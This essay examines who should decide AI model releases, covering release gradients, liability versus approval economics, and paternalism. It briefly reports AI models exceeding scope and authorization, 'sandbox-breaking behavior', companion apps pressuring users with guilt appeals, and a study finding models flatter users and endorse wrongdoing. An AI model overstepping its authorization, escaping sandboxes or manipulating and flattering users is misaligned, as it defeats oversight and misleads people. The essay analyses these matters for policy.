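# Who should decide on the release of AI models: collective or individual control

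## What is decided when an AI model is released, and who could decide it?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Releasing a model means making it available, in any form, to any number of people outside the firm that built it. A chat website open to everyone and a private login for twenty companies are both releases.

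The company that developed a model usually decides alone whether to release it. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) observed that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, mostly by weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms in private. Eighteen people from AI companies, universities and civil society signed the paper. A release also affects the model's users and many people who never chose to use it, so people disagree about who should control the decision. Under individual control, one party decides. Under collective control, a body acting for many people, such as a government, an industry board or a citizens' assembly, makes the decision or can veto it.

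### Three decisions in one word

Releasing an AI model involves deciding whether to make it available at all, to whom, and on what terms. The terms include the price, the safeguards, the monitoring, and whether users receive the model's weights or only hosted access, which means using the model on the provider's servers.

A developer can make one decision to release a model but set different terms for different users, as Anthropic did in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable is open to all users, while Mythos is for organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The products differ in their safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*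 (2026) explains that filters in Fable block requests for attack code and for most biology research, and another Claude model answers instead.

For some customers, the terms of a release matter more than the release itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A novelist would hardly notice them, but a microbiologist without verification would be unable to use the model for much of her work.

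Timing complicates all three decisions. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) divides the release decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. It discusses only access for researchers, but its point about timing applies more widely. The right time to release a model depends on its test results and on outside conditions, such as which other models already exist.

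### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options along a line of six steps, using systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. (Irene Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.)

1. Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was an early example. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts. OpenAI released a successor in November.
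2. Gradual or staged release. The developer widens access over time and studies the risks in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Mythos took this path: a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers had it in June 2026, and Anthropic had widened its application programmes by November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, an announcement from the same month, also describes expanding access to trusted defenders.
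3. Hosted access. People use the model through a website or an app. ChatGPT began this way, and Fable 5.2 is available this way now.
4. API access. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a model on the provider's servers, so firms can build products on it and researchers can test it more systematically. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, is available only through an API according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).
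5. Downloadable. The developer publishes the weights but may keep back other parts, such as the training data. The usual name for publishing weights is open-weight release. The Chinese firm Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of such models, recorded 410,100 downloads within its first month.
6. Fully open. Weights, training data, code and documentation are all public. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together, reached this end of the line in 2022. It remains an example, since nobody can collect the copies.

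At steps 3 to 5, the developer can also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to selected people, a choice Solaiman treats separately.

The gradient is useful but not very exact. Staged release is a timetable, whereas the other steps are forms of access, and one model may pass through several of them. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that a spectrum also suggests that uses grow evenly with openness. They prefer to specify which part of the model a group can reach and what it may do with that part. For example, a model kept on the developer's own servers would look safe on the gradient, but the developer can still let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that such fine-tuning can override safeguards, sometimes without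 malicious intent.

Even a fully closed model can have effects. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate concerned a model that Anthropic was using internally. Rules that apply only at release would not cover such effects.

### Available does not mean usable

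Release determines what is available. Access, as Solaiman and colleagues use the term, is people's practical ability to use what is released. It depends on their money, equipment and skill, and on whether the model works well enough for their purpose, for example in their own language.

Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in early 2025, but by their figures, running even a compressed version on one's own machines took at least eight specialised Nvidia chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, needed about $256,000 worth of chips. People without the equipment could still use closed models such as GPT-4 through an API, because the developer paid for the hardware. A closed model with a free chat window may therefore reach far more people than an open one.

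The cost of running a model is not a dependable safeguard. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer, and outside companies offered Llama 3.1 through their own APIs, charging by the token (a short piece of text). Those companies set prices and limits for a model they had not built. So after an open-weight release, whoever hosts a copy decides some of the terms on which others use it.

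### Which steps a developer can reverse

A provider of hosted or API access can change the price, tighten the filters, block one customer or switch the model off. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models went out of service and came back with a new filter within about three weeks of their launch. Adjustments can also reduce blocking. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

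Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them on their own machines. Kembery and colleagues argue that a poor decision in one country therefore creates risks in every country, and that these risks last indefinitely. A hosting platform can delete its copy, which makes the model harder to find but leaves every earlier download in place. Restricting downloads to approved people helps somewhat, though Solaiman considers it unreliable because approved people can pass the files on.

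A reversible release can also become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Even when the weights stay secure, some effects of hosted access remain after it ends. After a provider closes an account, the customer still has the model's answers and may have used them to train another model, a practice called distillation.

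A developer's ability to change or withdraw a hosted model can protect the public but hurt users. A hospital or small firm that has built its work around the model may have to adapt without notice, whereas someone who runs a downloaded copy can keep the same version for as long as they like. Delaying a release has a similar drawback, because the developer can end the delay whenever it chooses but people do not get back the benefits they missed in the meantime.

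### The possible deciders

Five parties could control part of the decision. None of them combines the developer's knowledge of the model, the user's knowledge of their own needs, and the public's stake in the outcome.

| Decider | What it knows | What it gains from release | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | His own purpose and circumstances, but little about the model's faults | The use of the model | His money, privacy, work or health |
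| Developer | The model's design and test results, but less about effects on society | Revenue, customers, a lead over rivals | Its reputation and, at most, everything it owns |
| Industry body | What several developers have learned separately | Common standards and fewer repeated mistakes | Public trust, if the largest firms dominate it |
| Government | Threats and laws in its own country; about the model, mainly what developers disclose | Economic growth, better defences | Security if it is lax, lost benefits if it is strict, and blame either way |
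| Public | What people value and where harm lands, but few technical details | Better services, medicines and software | Harm that most people had no part in choosing |

The case for letting developers decide rests on their knowledge. Solaiman grants that they are the most likely to understand their own systems, but adds that judging the wider impact takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has. A company may also lack the incentive to handle access responsibly where that would conflict with its duties to its owners, as Kembery and colleagues point out.

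Liang and colleagues proposed an industry body. A developer would announce that a model was open for research, and researchers would submit short proposals. At least three members of a review board, including the developer, would assess each one. The board would then recommend approval, rejection or delay, and the developer would make the final decision. If the developer went against the board, the wider community would know. The developer would therefore have received collective advice and faced some embarrassment for ignoring it, but would have kept individual control because the board had no veto.

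Governments can go further because they can compel firms. They can also decide who gets a model and leave the other decisions to the firm. In June 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

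The public's role is the hardest to define, partly because people use "democratising AI" to mean two different things. One is that everyone can use the models. The other, which Liang and colleagues meant, is that many people should share in governing them through fair procedures. An open-weight release does much to widen use, but it may involve no shared governance, since one firm can make the decision and everyone else learns of it afterwards.

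### Two meanings of individual control

The phrase "individual control" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a user chooses for himself or that a single developer chooses for its own model. A man deciding whether to let a chatbot draft his letters mainly affects his own letters, so the ordinary case for personal liberty applies to him fairly easily. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it decided for its customers, its competitors' customers and people who have never heard of Z.ai, and no border or contract could contain the effects.

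An argument for the user's freedom does not necessarily support the developer's. Developers can appeal to property and free enterprise, but those arguments concern a right to act on others and need a separate defence. The two kinds of individual control can also conflict. A law requiring developers to disclose known dangers would reduce their control but help users exercise theirs.

### Harm to others, harm to oneself

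In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a decision. A neighbour's late party, for example, keeps the rest of the street awake. Solaiman and colleagues record that people have used AI image generators to forge intimate pictures of minors, which harms children who never used the generators. Externalities can also be good. Mozilla uses Mythos to find security flaws in its Firefox browser, which benefits everyone who uses Firefox, including people who have never used an AI model.

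An internality is a harm that people do to themselves because ignorance or bias keeps them from taking it into account when they choose. For example, a teenager may take up smoking because he is sure he can stop next year, or an office worker may paste her medical records into a hosted chatbot without knowing that sensitive inputs can leak. If she knew of the risk, weighed it properly and went ahead, the harm would still fall on her, but it would not be an internality.

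Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools, which neither idea measures. A model that repeats dangerous instructions from the first page of search results adds little, but it may add a lot if it corrects the errors in them. Bateman and colleagues stress that marginal risk depends on the baseline, and that choosing a baseline is an open research problem. If the baseline includes existing models, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little to the one before, even as the total danger climbs.

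When a release adds a harm, who should decide depends partly on who bears the harm and whether the person choosing understands it. If the harm falls only on a user who understands it, the case for overruling him is weak. If he does not understand it, a clear warning may be enough to leave the choice with him. But a warning to the user does not protect other people, such as a child shown in a forged picture.

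## When do harms to outsiders justify collective control?

A developer that does not pay for the harm its model does to outsiders has no financial reason to take that harm into account, so it will sometimes release a model even when the harm to other people exceeds what the release earns. This is the usual economic argument for giving someone besides the developer a say, and it holds even if the developer is honest and understands its model perfectly. The argument is not conclusive, because courts can also make a developer pay for harm, and collective decisions have their own drawbacks.

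### One release under three rules

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million but have a 2% chance of causing an $8 billion loss to people who took no part in the release. The expected loss is 2% of $8 billion, or $160 million. Counting everyone, the release loses $60 million on average, so it should not go ahead. But the developer's decision depends on how much of the loss it expects to pay.

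| Rule | Expected payment | Developer's expected result | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | +100 | Release |
| Full liability, and enough money to pay | 160 | −60 | Withhold |
| Full liability, but the developer owns only 1,000 | 20 | +80 | Release |

Under limited liability, a developer that owns 1,000 cannot lose more than that, even if it causes a loss of 8,000. If the chance of that loss is 2%, the developer's expected payment is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. This is less than the 100 it gains from release, so it releases the model, and outsiders bear the other 140 of expected loss. A developer able to pay in full would release only if the chance of the loss were below 1.25%, but one with 1,000 to lose would release at any chance below 10%. At a 2% chance, a developer would hold back only if it owned more than 5,000.

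The 2% must be the risk that the release adds. If other models already expose outsiders to a 1.5% chance of the same loss, and this one raises the chance to 2%, it adds only 40 in expected loss and the calculation favours release.

Some losses to outsiders are transfers to other people and should not count toward a release's total harm. If a translator loses customers to a cheap AI model, her former customers keep the money they would have paid her. She may have a good claim to help on grounds of fairness, but her loss does not show that the release destroys more value than it creates. When a cyberattack forces a hospital to close its emergency room, the patients' loss does count, because nobody else gains the care they lose.

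### What collective decisions cost

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that harm to outsiders does not by itself justify collective control. Individuals who decide alone impose external costs on one another, but a group has to spend time and effort reaching agreement, which Buchanan and Tullock also counted as a cost. By their test, a collective body should decide on a model's release only if that lowers the sum of the two costs.

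The number of people who must agree to a decision affects both the harm to outsiders and the effort spent bargaining. If any one person may act alone, nobody has to bargain, but outsiders have no protection. Requiring everyone's agreement prevents people from being harmed without their consent, but it lets one holdout block the decision or demand a payment for his vote. If each AI model needed the whole world's consent, outsiders would be completely protected, but no developer would ever release one. The rule that minimizes the total of harm and bargaining effort usually requires more than one person's agreement but less than everyone's.

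Private bargaining could in principle solve the problem without a collective body. In the example, outsiders could pay the developer 120 to withhold the model. The developer would get 120 instead of 100, and the outsiders would lose 120 instead of an expected 160. But the outsiders are millions of strangers who may not know that the model exists, and each would prefer that someone else paid.

A collective body that blocks the release saves 60, but it also has to review harmless releases to find the harmful one. If one release in ten resembles the example and the other nine are harmless, ten reviews together save 60. Reviewing everything is then worthwhile only if the average review costs less than 6, including the cost of delay. Exempting plainly harmless releases would justify a much more thorough review of the rest, at a cost of anything under 60 if only the harmful release remained.

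Collective decisions can also harm people who did not agree to them. Under majority rule, 51 of 100 people can impose a burden on the other 49. If a parliament blocks a model because criminals might misuse it, the decision also harms a small firm that wanted to use the model to check its own software. Individual and collective control are therefore both imperfect, since each leaves some people with consequences they did not choose.

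### Benefits that outsiders would lose

Benefits to outsiders have the opposite effect, since a developer that isn't paid for them may release too little. Anthropic, for example, collects nothing from the people who get a safer browser because Mozilla uses Mythos. Suppose the release in the example also brings outsiders benefits worth 90. The total gain is now 190 against an expected loss of 160, so society gains 30 on balance. A developer under full liability would still withhold the model, because it would pay for the harm and receive nothing for the outside benefits.

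A regulator may make the same mistake for a different reason. People harmed by an approved model know whom to blame, but people whose software would have had fewer holes if the regulator had not blocked a model will probably never find out. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to block too many models. A regulator whose legal duty covers only safety also has no authority to count the 90.

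Mistakes by courts also discourage useful releases. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the risk of unpredictable lawsuits discourages entry and innovation, which matters most where society gains more from an activity than the firm does. A developer that would earn 100 from a harmless model might not release it if there were a 2% chance that a court would wrongly hold the developer liable for a loss of 8,000, because the expected liability would be 160. Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that the state gather some information about risk in advance and set safety standards. A firm that complied would face lower penalties or, in some situations, no liability.

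A clear standard can encourage a release that the fear of lawsuits would have prevented, even though regulation is usually expected to slow releases. The argument requires a standard that tracks danger reasonably well. If a developer can meet the standard without removing the 2% risk, exempting it from liability leads it to release too much again.

### Liability or rules in advance

Under liability, the developer decides whether to release a model and pays later if it causes harm, while under pre-release approval an authority decides before anyone knows the outcome. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. His article is about accidents in general, but all four factors apply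 to AI.

Liability suits activities that the injurer understands better than any official could. That favours leaving the choice to AI developers, who usually know their own models best. But a government may know more about the people who would misuse a model, such as which criminal groups are looking for a way into the power grid. Often neither side knows much, because some effects appear only after many people have used a model for months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the only way to deal with such risks is "to ship product and learn". Developers would then learn about the risks by releasing the model, which leaves open how many people should be exposed in the meantime.

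**Ability to pay.** The developer with 1,000 in the worked example is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay 8,000 but cannot collect the full amount. Some AI companies are worth far more than the $5 billion that would make the developer in the example cautious. But the losses that worry people most, such as those from an epidemic, would exceed any company's wealth. Small developers could pay for much less damage, and a person who alters a downloaded model at home could pay for very little.

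Insurance could close part of this gap. If the law required the developer to insure the full 8,000, an insurer that agreed with the 2% estimate would charge at least 160. The developer would then withhold the model, even though no official had forbidden it. The insurer's estimate of the risk would also replace the developer's, which helps if the developer is too optimistic.

Insurers may not be willing to cover AI developers, however. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) cite a 2025 *Financial Times* report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from companies' policies. They take this as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. If insurance is voluntary, an exclusion leaves the developer with more to lose, but victims can collect no more than the developer owns. If insurance is compulsory and nobody will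 sell it, the requirement amounts to a ban, which insurers have imposed without weighing any benefit to outsiders.

Liability deters a developer less when victims may be unable to sue successfully. Suppose the developer can pay any sum, but victims have only an even chance of bringing a successful claim. Its expected payment falls from 160 to 80, so it releases the model. AI harms can be hard to trace. A pensioner who loses her savings to a caller imitating her grandson's voice may never learn that software produced the voice, let alone which model. The provider of a hosted model may have records that help identify the user, but someone running a downloaded copy need not keep any. A court would also have to divide the blame among the fraudster, whoever removed the model's safeguards, and the developer.

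Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, examined a tax as a supplement to liability when some victims would not sue. In his analysis, the state should use liability fully and tax only to make up for the missing suits. In the example, the developer would face expected damages of 80 and pay a tax of another 80. An advantage of liability is that the state need not estimate the expected harm beforehand, since the injurer pays for whatever harm occurs. A tax loses that advantage, and so does pre-release approval, because the authority needs some estimate of the probability of harm (2% in the example) and its size (8,000).

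In a survey of accident law, Shavell counts legal fees, the disputants' time and the running of the courts as administrative costs of liability. These costs arise mostly after something has gone wrong, while an approval system also has to examine releases that would never have hurt anyone. Liability is therefore much cheaper for the many small products that firms build on existing models. The difference shrinks for frontier models, because few companies make them and a review costing a few million dollars is small compared with a possible loss of $8 billion.

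Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be handled mainly through liability, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules. AI releases can cause either kind of harm. If a coding assistant deletes a company's customer records, the company knows what happened and whose product did it, and can probably recover its loss from a solvent provider. If a model helps unknown attackers shut down hospitals in several countries, the victims may be unable to identify the attackers or the model, and the developer could not pay them all. The case for pre-release approval is much stronger for that kind of harm than for the many harms that courts can handle. A developer whose model could cause both kinds might need permission to release it and still owe damages afterwards.

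### A model of testing before release

Shavell's factors do not settle what to do when nobody knows how harmful an AI model will be, as is usual with a new one. Guerreiro and colleagues built a mathematical model for this case and have revised it several times since 2023. The newest version, from May 2026, is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

1. A single developer has a finished AI model, and nobody knows how much harm it will do. In the first period, which stands for the short run, the developer chooses a price and decides how many households may buy the model.
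2. A household buys if the model is worth more to it than the price plus the harm it expects to suffer from its own use. Each purchase also does a little harm to every household, including those that bought nothing.
3. Use during the first period may reveal how harmful the model is. The more users there are, the likelier this becomes.
4. In the second period, which stands for the long run, the developer releases the model to everyone or withdraws it.

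The developer has no competitor and can charge each user the full amount the model is worth to them, *b*. Let *h* be the expected harm that one more user does to each of *N* households, and let *χ* be 1 if the developer suffers the same harm as a single household and 0 if it suffers none. A planner who cares about everybody would release the model to all households at once if *b* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*h*, while an unregulated developer would do so if *b* ≥ *χh*. In the worked example, the planner compares a benefit of 100 with a total harm of 160, but the developer counts only its own small share of that harm.

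When immediate release is too risky, the planner releases the model to a limited group rather than banning it, because being able to stop after bad news is valuable. Suppose that the 2% in the example is the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, and that a limited test would certainly reveal it. The developer could then release the model in the 98% of cases without the flaw, for an expected gain of 98 before the cost of the test. Releasing without a test loses 60 on average, and never releasing gains nothing. A test that found three out of four flaws would still be worthwhile. The developer would release in 98.5% of cases, and the remaining 0.5% risk of releasing a flawed model would reduce the expected gain from 98.5 to 58.5.

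The test itself exposes people to harm, so its size matters. Guerreiro and colleagues set the chance of learning the answer from *m* users at (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users that makes learning certain and *α* lies between 0 and 1. Each additional user therefore adds less to the chance of learning than the one before. If *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is ½, 100 users give a 10% chance and 2,500 users give a 50% chance. The best test size depends on the ratio of the expected value of the information to the net harm of exposing one more user. With *α* at ½, doubling that ratio quadruples the best size, up to a maximum of *κ*.

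When expected harm is moderate, an unregulated developer releases a model to everyone, while the planner would test it first. When expected harm is high, the developer also tests, but on more people than the planner would, because it bears so little of the harm to them. After the test, it keeps some models on the market that the planner would withdraw.

Developers may restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic did something close to that with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos. Regulators in other fields already order or supervise limited tests. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "sandboxes", in which firms try a new product on a small number of customers, in 2015, and more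 than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them.

### Liability when everyone agrees about the risk

The original version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumed that the developer and the regulator had the same beliefs about risk. The developer chose how novel to make its AI model, and a more novel model was more useful but had less certain harms. The paper also assumed that testing the model on a tiny group would fully reveal the harm.

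Approval alone did not produce the best outcome in that version. The regulator could order a test and block a model that turned out too harmful, but the developer still built models that were too novel. For example, if the regulator passes any model whose benefit exceeds its harm, and the benefit is 100, models with harms of 90 and 10 both pass. The developer earns the same from both, so it has almost no reason to spend money on building the safer one.

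Liability alone worked perfectly, without a regulator's approval, as long as the developer could pay any amount in damages. The developer's profit then equalled the gain to society, so it chose the right level of novelty, tested when it should, and withdrew models that did more harm than good.

This result did not hold under limited liability. Guerreiro and colleagues capped the payment in each period at the developer's revenue, a tighter limit than in the worked example. With revenue of 100 and a 2% risk of harm, the developer would expect to pay only 2. Once a test had revealed the true harm, the developer still made the right decision, because a model that caused enormous damage would cost it all its revenue. Before the test, it took too much risk, both in what it built and in how readily it skipped testing.

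Compulsory testing combined with liability solved most of the problem, even with the cap. The test stopped developers from gambling on an unknown harm, and the prospect of paying for harm guided their decision afterwards. This combination gave the best outcome whenever a test was worth having. It wasted time when a model was safe enough to release immediately, but not much if the test was short compared with the model's useful life. The three economists recommended this combination in 2023 and counted it as an advantage that developers would not need official approval.

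The 2023 version also shows that a planner who can test a model and withdraw it may choose a more novel one than an unregulated developer would, because being ready to withdraw a model makes it safer to try something ambitious.

### What disagreement changes

By the March 2025 version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had revised their theory so that the developer sincerely believes its model is safer than the regulator thinks, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. Even the field's pioneers disagree about AI's risks. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, fellow Turing Award winners, consider the fears overblown.

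Liability then fails even without a cap. Suppose the developer in the worked example thinks the chance of disaster is 1%, and the regulator thinks it is 2%. The developer expects to pay 80, sees a profit of 20, and releases the model. The regulator expects society to lose 60. The gap of 80 between these results comes entirely from their different estimates of the expected loss. Raising the penalty does little to deter a developer that is confident it will never have to pay, and nothing to deter one that sees no risk at all.

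A charge before release, based on the regulator's own estimate, works better. If the developer had to pay 160 in advance, it would withhold the model whatever it believed. But an optimistic developer would still want to test the model on too many people, because it expects good results and a profitable general release afterwards. To correct for that, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is and set a higher charge for more optimistic developers. A developer that understood this would pretend to be more worried than it was.

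In Guerreiro and colleagues' 2026 version, the best policy is therefore compulsory testing followed by approval. The regulator either allows general release at once or sets a maximum number of test users. After the test, it permits general release or orders withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator would like to reach more users than the limit allows, and so stops at the limit.

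The recommendation has thus moved from testing with liability to testing with approval. Disagreement explains why liability was dropped, but it doesn't explain the whole change. Approval replaced liability partly because the newer version no longer lets the developer choose how novel its model will be, and that choice was why approval alone fell short in 2023.

| Policy | 2023: shared beliefs, developer chooses novelty | 2026: finished model, developer may be more optimistic |
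|---|---|---|
| Approval, with testing where needed | Models too novel | Best outcome |
| Liability without a cap | Best outcome | Too much release |
| Liability capped at revenue | Right decision after the test, wrong decisions before it | Too much release in both periods, even with shared beliefs |
| Compulsory testing with capped liability | Best outcome where testing is worthwhile | No separate result |

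The results for capped liability differ because the test in the 2026 version leaves some uncertainty. After the test, the developer can still take the remaining risk, knowing it will not pay for the worst outcomes. The 2026 policy of testing and approval still works when liability is capped because it does not rely on collecting money.

Real developers both disagree with regulators and choose what to build, but the 2023 version includes only the choice and the 2026 version only the disagreement. Read together, they reasonably support requiring approval for a risky release and keeping the developer liable afterward, though neither proves that this combination is best. Liability would give the developer some reason to build the model with a harm of 10 instead of 90, even if optimism weakened the effect.

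### The assumptions behind the results

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so when they call testing with approval the best outcome, they mean it is best if the regulator is right about the risk. Suppose the true chance of disaster in the example is 1%, not the 2% the regulator believes. The expected loss is then 80, and blocking the release forgoes a net gain of 20. The theory doesn't allow for this error, because it assumes that the developer is the optimist and judges the result by the regulator's beliefs. It shows how a well-informed regulator could overcome a developer's optimism, but whether regulators are better informed about AI is an empirical question.

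The theory also assumes that the developer captures the whole benefit of its model through the price. Nobody outside the sale gains anything, so a regulator does not have to consider the safer browser or the 90 of outside benefit. Adding such benefits would raise the level of risk at which society should accept a release and increase the loss from wrongly refusing one.

For dangerous misuse, the assumption that matters most is that each additional user adds the same expected harm, so a small test group can reveal what a large one would experience. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because a few thousand patients will run into the problem. It is doubtful for a model that could help somebody build a weapon. If the testers are a thousand carefully chosen companies, they do not include the one person in ten million who would misuse the model, so a test without incidents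 is little evidence of what that person would do. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a model do harm, makes up for that person's absence better than adding more ordinary users would.

The main results also hold only if the developer can reverse the release. When it cannot, the three economists would permit the release if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm, and otherwise forbid it. In the worked example, the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit by 60, so they would forbid the release. But this special case assumes that the first release is the irreversible one, whereas a developer that plans to publish a model's weights can offer hosted access first, learn from it, and publish later. Information is worth more before an open-weight release because the developer cannot correct the decision afterwards.

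The theory makes taxes look worse than they need to because it compares approval with a tax at a fixed rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could copy their approval policy if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the number of users differed from the number the regulator wanted. Such a tax would amount to approval, and the regulator would need the same knowledge to set it. Their model also assumes a regulator that works without delay or political pressure and whose tests have no fixed cost. They acknowledge that dominant firms may bend regulation to their own interests and that the cost of compliance could hold back innovation. A society applying Buchanan and Tullock's test would have to count these problems, and they could cancel out the 60 that blocking the release would save.

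The theory has only one developer and one country, so a refusal keeps the model off the market. With competitors, a refusal may only change whose model people use. In the basic version, households also account for harm to themselves when they decide what to pay. If they overlook that harm, the developer can charge more, and the gap between its choice and the planner's widens further.

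## What if users do not understand the risks to themselves?

Unlike an outsider, a user can refuse a model that might harm them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for leaving such choices to adults. He argued that society may use force against an adult to prevent harm to other people, but not solely for the adult's own good, which philosophers call the harm principle.

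Mill also argued on practical grounds that an adult usually cares more about his own life than any official does, and knows far more about it. He thought that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. For example, a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening knows better than a regulator what his evenings were like before.

### The unsafe bridge

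Mill allowed an exception. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the officer may pull him back. Mill saw no real loss of liberty in this, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

Mill's exception is narrow. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn the man and let him decide, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill would let the officer stop a child, someone delirious, or anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. It is hard to say whether that last group ever includes adults who have spent months talking to an affectionate chatbot.

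The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), called this kind of interference soft paternalism. A soft paternalist stops people only when their choice is not truly their own, for example because they lack an important fact, while a hard paternalist also overrules informed choices. Suppose a woman wants to use a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner. A regulator who makes her read about its risks before she signs up is a soft paternalist, but one who forbids her to use it even after she has understood them is a hard paternalist.

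Nobody knows everything about a product, so a regulator could call almost any choice uninformed. A stricter test is whether the missing fact would have changed the decision. The man on the bridge would turn back if he knew it was unsafe, but many people would keep using their chatbot after learning that it sometimes invents book titles.

### What users may not know

Developers sometimes know about a risk that users don't. Tests might show, for example, that a model gets one drug dose in fifty wrong. The natural remedy is disclosure. Mill accepted a rule that sellers must label poisons, because any buyer would want to know that he has bought one. Disclosure also gives the developer a reason to fix the fault, since in the theory of Guerreiro and colleagues users pay less for a model that they expect to harm them. The warning should appear when a user asks about a dose, because hardly anyone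 will see it on page 30 of the terms of service.

Other facts are not yet known to anyone, such as how ten years of daily conversation with a chatbot affects a person who starts at the age of eight. The developer can disclose only its uncertainty, so the better remedy is testing with a limited number of informed adult volunteers. The tests must run long enough for the harm to appear, because a four-week trial cannot rule out an effect that takes ten years to develop.

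Users also cannot notice some harms while they happen. If a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother and it tells him that he was right, he will feel well advised even if he was wrong. He may know that chatbots flatter people and still miss the flattery in this answer. Design rules suit such harms because they change the product instead of relying on the user's vigilance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to a user's goodbye with guilt appeals or other emotional pressure to stay. A rule could forbid such pressure while still letting people use the apps.

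Age limits make sense where the user's judgment is the problem and more information would not help. A ban is like seizing the man on the bridge. It is justified only if the harm is severe, warnings and design changes cannot reduce it enough, and few informed people would want the product.

### Do people prefer answers that mislead them?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them and approve of their actions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one example, reproduced by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was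 that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised the park.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or an unflattering model. Those who had the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it.

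Labeling replies as AI-generated did not help much. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The second group trusted the reply less, but its flattery affected their judgment just as strongly.

These experiments had no neutral model. The unflattering one gave responses that disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised. The brother who never gets an apology bears part of the harm, so the harm from flattery is partly an externality.

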